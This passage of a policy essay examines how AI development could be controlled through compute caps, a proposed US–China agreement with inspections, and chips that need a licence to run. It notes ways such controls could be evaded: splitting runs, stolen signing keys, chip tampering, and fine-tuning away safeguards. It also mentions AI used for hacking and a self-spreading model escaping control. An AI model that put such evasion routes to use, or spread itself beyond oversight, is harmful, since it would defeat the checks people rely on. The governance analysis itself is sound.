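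Foreign providers would have to make the same customer checks. American officials alleged that Moonshot had used chips in Thailand, where checks by American cloud companies would have missed it. The United States could make these checks a condition of selling chips to data centres abroad, which would work as long as those data centres had no other supplier.

### Developers abroad

National rules don't bind foreign developers that train on their own chips. Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, and the UK's AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. An American ban on further training might therefore keep a new ability off the internet for only about half a year. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. If China paused too, but nobody enforced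 the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

All of these figures describe how rivals catch up while the leaders keep advancing. If the leaders stopped, their rivals would have fewer published methods to learn from and no newer models to distil, so catching up could take longer. But it could be faster if researchers and investors moved to countries that still allowed the work.

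A delay of a few months may be enough for a government that wants time to repair software before criminals can attack it. A longer delay requires at least an agreement between the United States and China. MIRI argues that the rest of the world needn't join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter or detect most outsiders. This is plausible for countries with no chip industry, but much less so for China, which already makes some notable AI chips. The plan therefore depends on China joining the coalition.

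### The strictest proposal

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would stop anyone, anywhere, from training more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades. Its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues treat protection against misuse as an additional benefit.

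| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Fine-tuning an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

V4-Pro's pre-training run would have been nearly ten times the limit. Developers could apply for exceptions in fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, and everyone could keep using existing models. Before a run that needs approval, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The inspectors could ask for checkpoints and halt the run if the model seemed dangerous.

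Within 120 days, each country would have to have every cluster above the 16-chip limit in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into one and use them remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared jobs to check the operators' declarations. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the agreement.

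A cap on compute isn't enough, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on hidden distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses, such as finding drugs. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to make this monitoring feasible. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and an agency might want to monitor many of them too.

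The United States and China would govern the agreement through a two-member council, which they could enlarge later. A member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site anywhere. If the council approved unanimously, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But either power could block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on satellites, spies and defectors. People who report violations would receive asylum and protection under the agreement.

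A country that broke the rules would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it if it began developing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready for such an agreement and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as exchanging information about data centres.

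Even this agreement leaves large gaps for misuse. Fine-tuning V4-Pro on 1,000 examples takes less than a two-thousandth of the compute at which monitoring begins, so people could still weaken a model's safeguards unobserved. Training V4-Pro on all 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's account of distillation would need approval but would not be forbidden. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and people could keep running them. The agreement would not have hindered the spies who used Claude for hacking. The threat from misuse would not grow much under the agreement, and defenders would have time to catch up, though without better models to help them.

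### Chips that need a licence to run

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves enforced the rules. In one design, a chip runs large jobs only while it holds a digital licence, which expires unless a regulator renews it. The regulator could then stop an illegal run by refusing to renew the licence.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI chips could enforce licensing rules. The manufacturer seals each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor that can monitor everything going in and out. When the owner starts a large job, the second processor blocks it unless it finds a valid licence. The processors in a data centre can combine their records to prove that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing anything else about it. If somebody opens the case, the chip erases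 its secret keys, and it could also destroy itself by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

This technology is only partly developed. Some AI chips can already encrypt data while they work on it, although in early 2025 they couldn't yet do so for jobs spread over many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could resist secret tampering by a capable state, with cruder versions possible within months. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025. They hope engineers could fit the mechanism to existing chips in another year or two, but only if officials already know where the chips are. Barnett wrote in 2026 that the technology still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect compromises on security in early versions.

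Chips that need a licence to run large jobs could fail in several ways. An owner has physical access to the chip and years to find a weakness, and a method that bypasses the restriction on one chip would probably work on every chip of that design. A thief or corrupt official with the regulator's signing key could issue licences to anyone. An evader could also split a large training run into jobs too small to need a licence, unless the chips can reliably detect that the jobs are parts of one run.

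It is also hard to choose how long a licence should last. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install an update every three months. If licences lasted that long, a company could renew on the first day of an 87-day run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and finish before the regulator could refuse the next renewal. A one-week licence would solve this, but then a week-long breakdown at the licensing office could stop every large job that hospitals and banks run on such chips.

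Whoever controls the licences could also switch off a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several states could have to agree to changes in the rules. This would protect only countries that have a vote, which leaves out those that just buy the chips.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments that don't want strict control now may want it later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make it much harder or impossible by then, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

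| Development | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Governments can't track existing chips | With difficulty |
| They can't track new chip production | With difficulty |
| Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Yes |
| Distributed training improves | With difficulty |
| Training methods keep getting more efficient | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI, or longer reasoning, make training limits useless | Almost impossible |
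| Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Such a model is released or stolen | Almost impossible |
| A model that can survive and spread by itself is released | Almost impossible |
| Society comes to depend on AI, and the public supports it | With difficulty |
| AI companies gain political influence | Yes |
| States refuse international inspections | Yes |
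| States don't punish violations | Yes |
| Power shifts among countries, or the United States and China go to war | With difficulty |

Several of these developments make others worse. If governments lose track of chips, for example, distributed training becomes more dangerous because evaders have more hardware. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and some are debatable. He considers a refusal of inspections reversible because leaders can change their minds, but a ten-year refusal could allow several of the irreversible developments to happen.

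The five that Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse concern knowledge or software, which people can copy. He therefore wants governments to control training before a dangerous model exists. Until then, they can let people run any existing model. Afterwards, they would have to monitor what people run, even on clusters of a few chips. A model that spread by itself would be worse still. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet, or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and says that even this might not be enough.

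Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model is very broad. It includes models that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, and models that someone could modify to do so. It would be hard to show that no model of 2026 meets this definition. If one does, it may already be too late to rely on controlling training alone. Barnett says that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and he takes this as a reason to act early. A critic could reply that the same argument would have supported a halt in any earlier year.

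The steps he wants governments to take now are modest compared with the full agreement, and none of them stops anyone from training a model. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production in a few countries, pay for research on monitoring, require developers to report their models' abilities, and start talking with rival governments.

### What strict control would cost

Strict control requires a lot of surveillance. Under the agreement, officials would track researchers' careers, and foreign inspectors would look through companies' code and data. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that hardly any individuals own 16 H100s. They also argue that limits on research reduce the need to watch ordinary people. If methods improved 3-fold a year, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to one within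 about two and a half years to keep the same level of protection. If methods improved 10-fold a year, they would have to do so within 14 months. After that, they would have to monitor home computers. This is a fair argument for limiting research once a government has decided on a permanent cap, but it is also a good reason to hesitate before deciding on one.

The restrictions would also prevent useful research. A better general training method might help a doctor as much as a criminal, and a more efficient AI chip saves electricity whatever people use it for. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they would allow work on specific applications, but much of the progress on those applications has come from general methods. The legal basis is also uncertain. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment someone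 thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

A rival state may refuse to join. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. But those countries already agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous to everyone. Without similar agreement about AI, the proposal has to rely on force. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as an act of aggression, but a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would have made no such promise, so a strike meant to prevent an uncertain disaster could start a war.

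The agreement would also concentrate power. Two governments would decide who may train any model large enough to matter, and each would learn a great deal about other countries' industries. Companies that already had the best models could keep using them, while a newcomer could never legally train one as good. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and obey its makers. Someone who worries mainly about hackers and stolen models has much less reason to accept it.

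Penalties are the hardest part to justify. The agreement calls for proportionate penalties, but Scher and colleagues expect that severe ones may be needed. They suggest that governments consider treating deliberate work on superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Their text also presumes that anyone who trains a model over the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. That would include a biologist who ran a 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP experiment without the right exception. A fairer law would require prosecutors to prove intent before seeking a long prison sentence, and would punish other violations with fines or confiscation of the chips.

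The reasonable cost of the rules depends on what they prevent. Suppose strict control costs the world $1 trillion a year in lost benefits for 20 years. If it prevents a single attack that would do $1 trillion in damage, it costs 20 times as much as the attack, even if the attack was otherwise certain. If we value the loss from human extinction at $10,000 trillion, strict control is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.2 percentage points.

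The case for the strictest rules therefore depends on the risk of extinction, mostly from misaligned AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that humanity would probably survive the catastrophes that misuse could cause. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and none had a way to measure the risk.

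### What a partial system can still do

A country could adopt the milder rules without joining any agreement. It could require developers to guard their model weights, make cloud providers check and report on their customers, register clusters above 16 H100s, track new chips and reward whistleblowers. A small, disciplined group with two hidden sites might still evade these rules, and a foreign state would.

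But several imperfect checks can stop many of the others. If an evader has to get past three independent checks and each catches half of those who try, only one in eight succeeds. The checks would not be fully independent in practice, since a group that can deceive a cloud provider is probably better than average at deceiving a chip registry too. The checks would still force evaders to spend more, employ more people and take longer, which would give investigators more to find.

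The milder rules also make it easier to respond when something goes wrong. If a developer reports a stolen checkpoint, officials with a chip registry and customer records know which data centres to warn and which sudden purchases to investigate. Officials can't get the file back, but they may find the thief before they have the hardware to use it on a large scale.

A government that is unsure how strict to be should start by recording sales of AI chips. It can pass a ban or a licensing law later if the danger turns out to be greater than it thought. Finding hundreds of thousands of unrecorded chips would take much longer than passing a law, and some would never be found.
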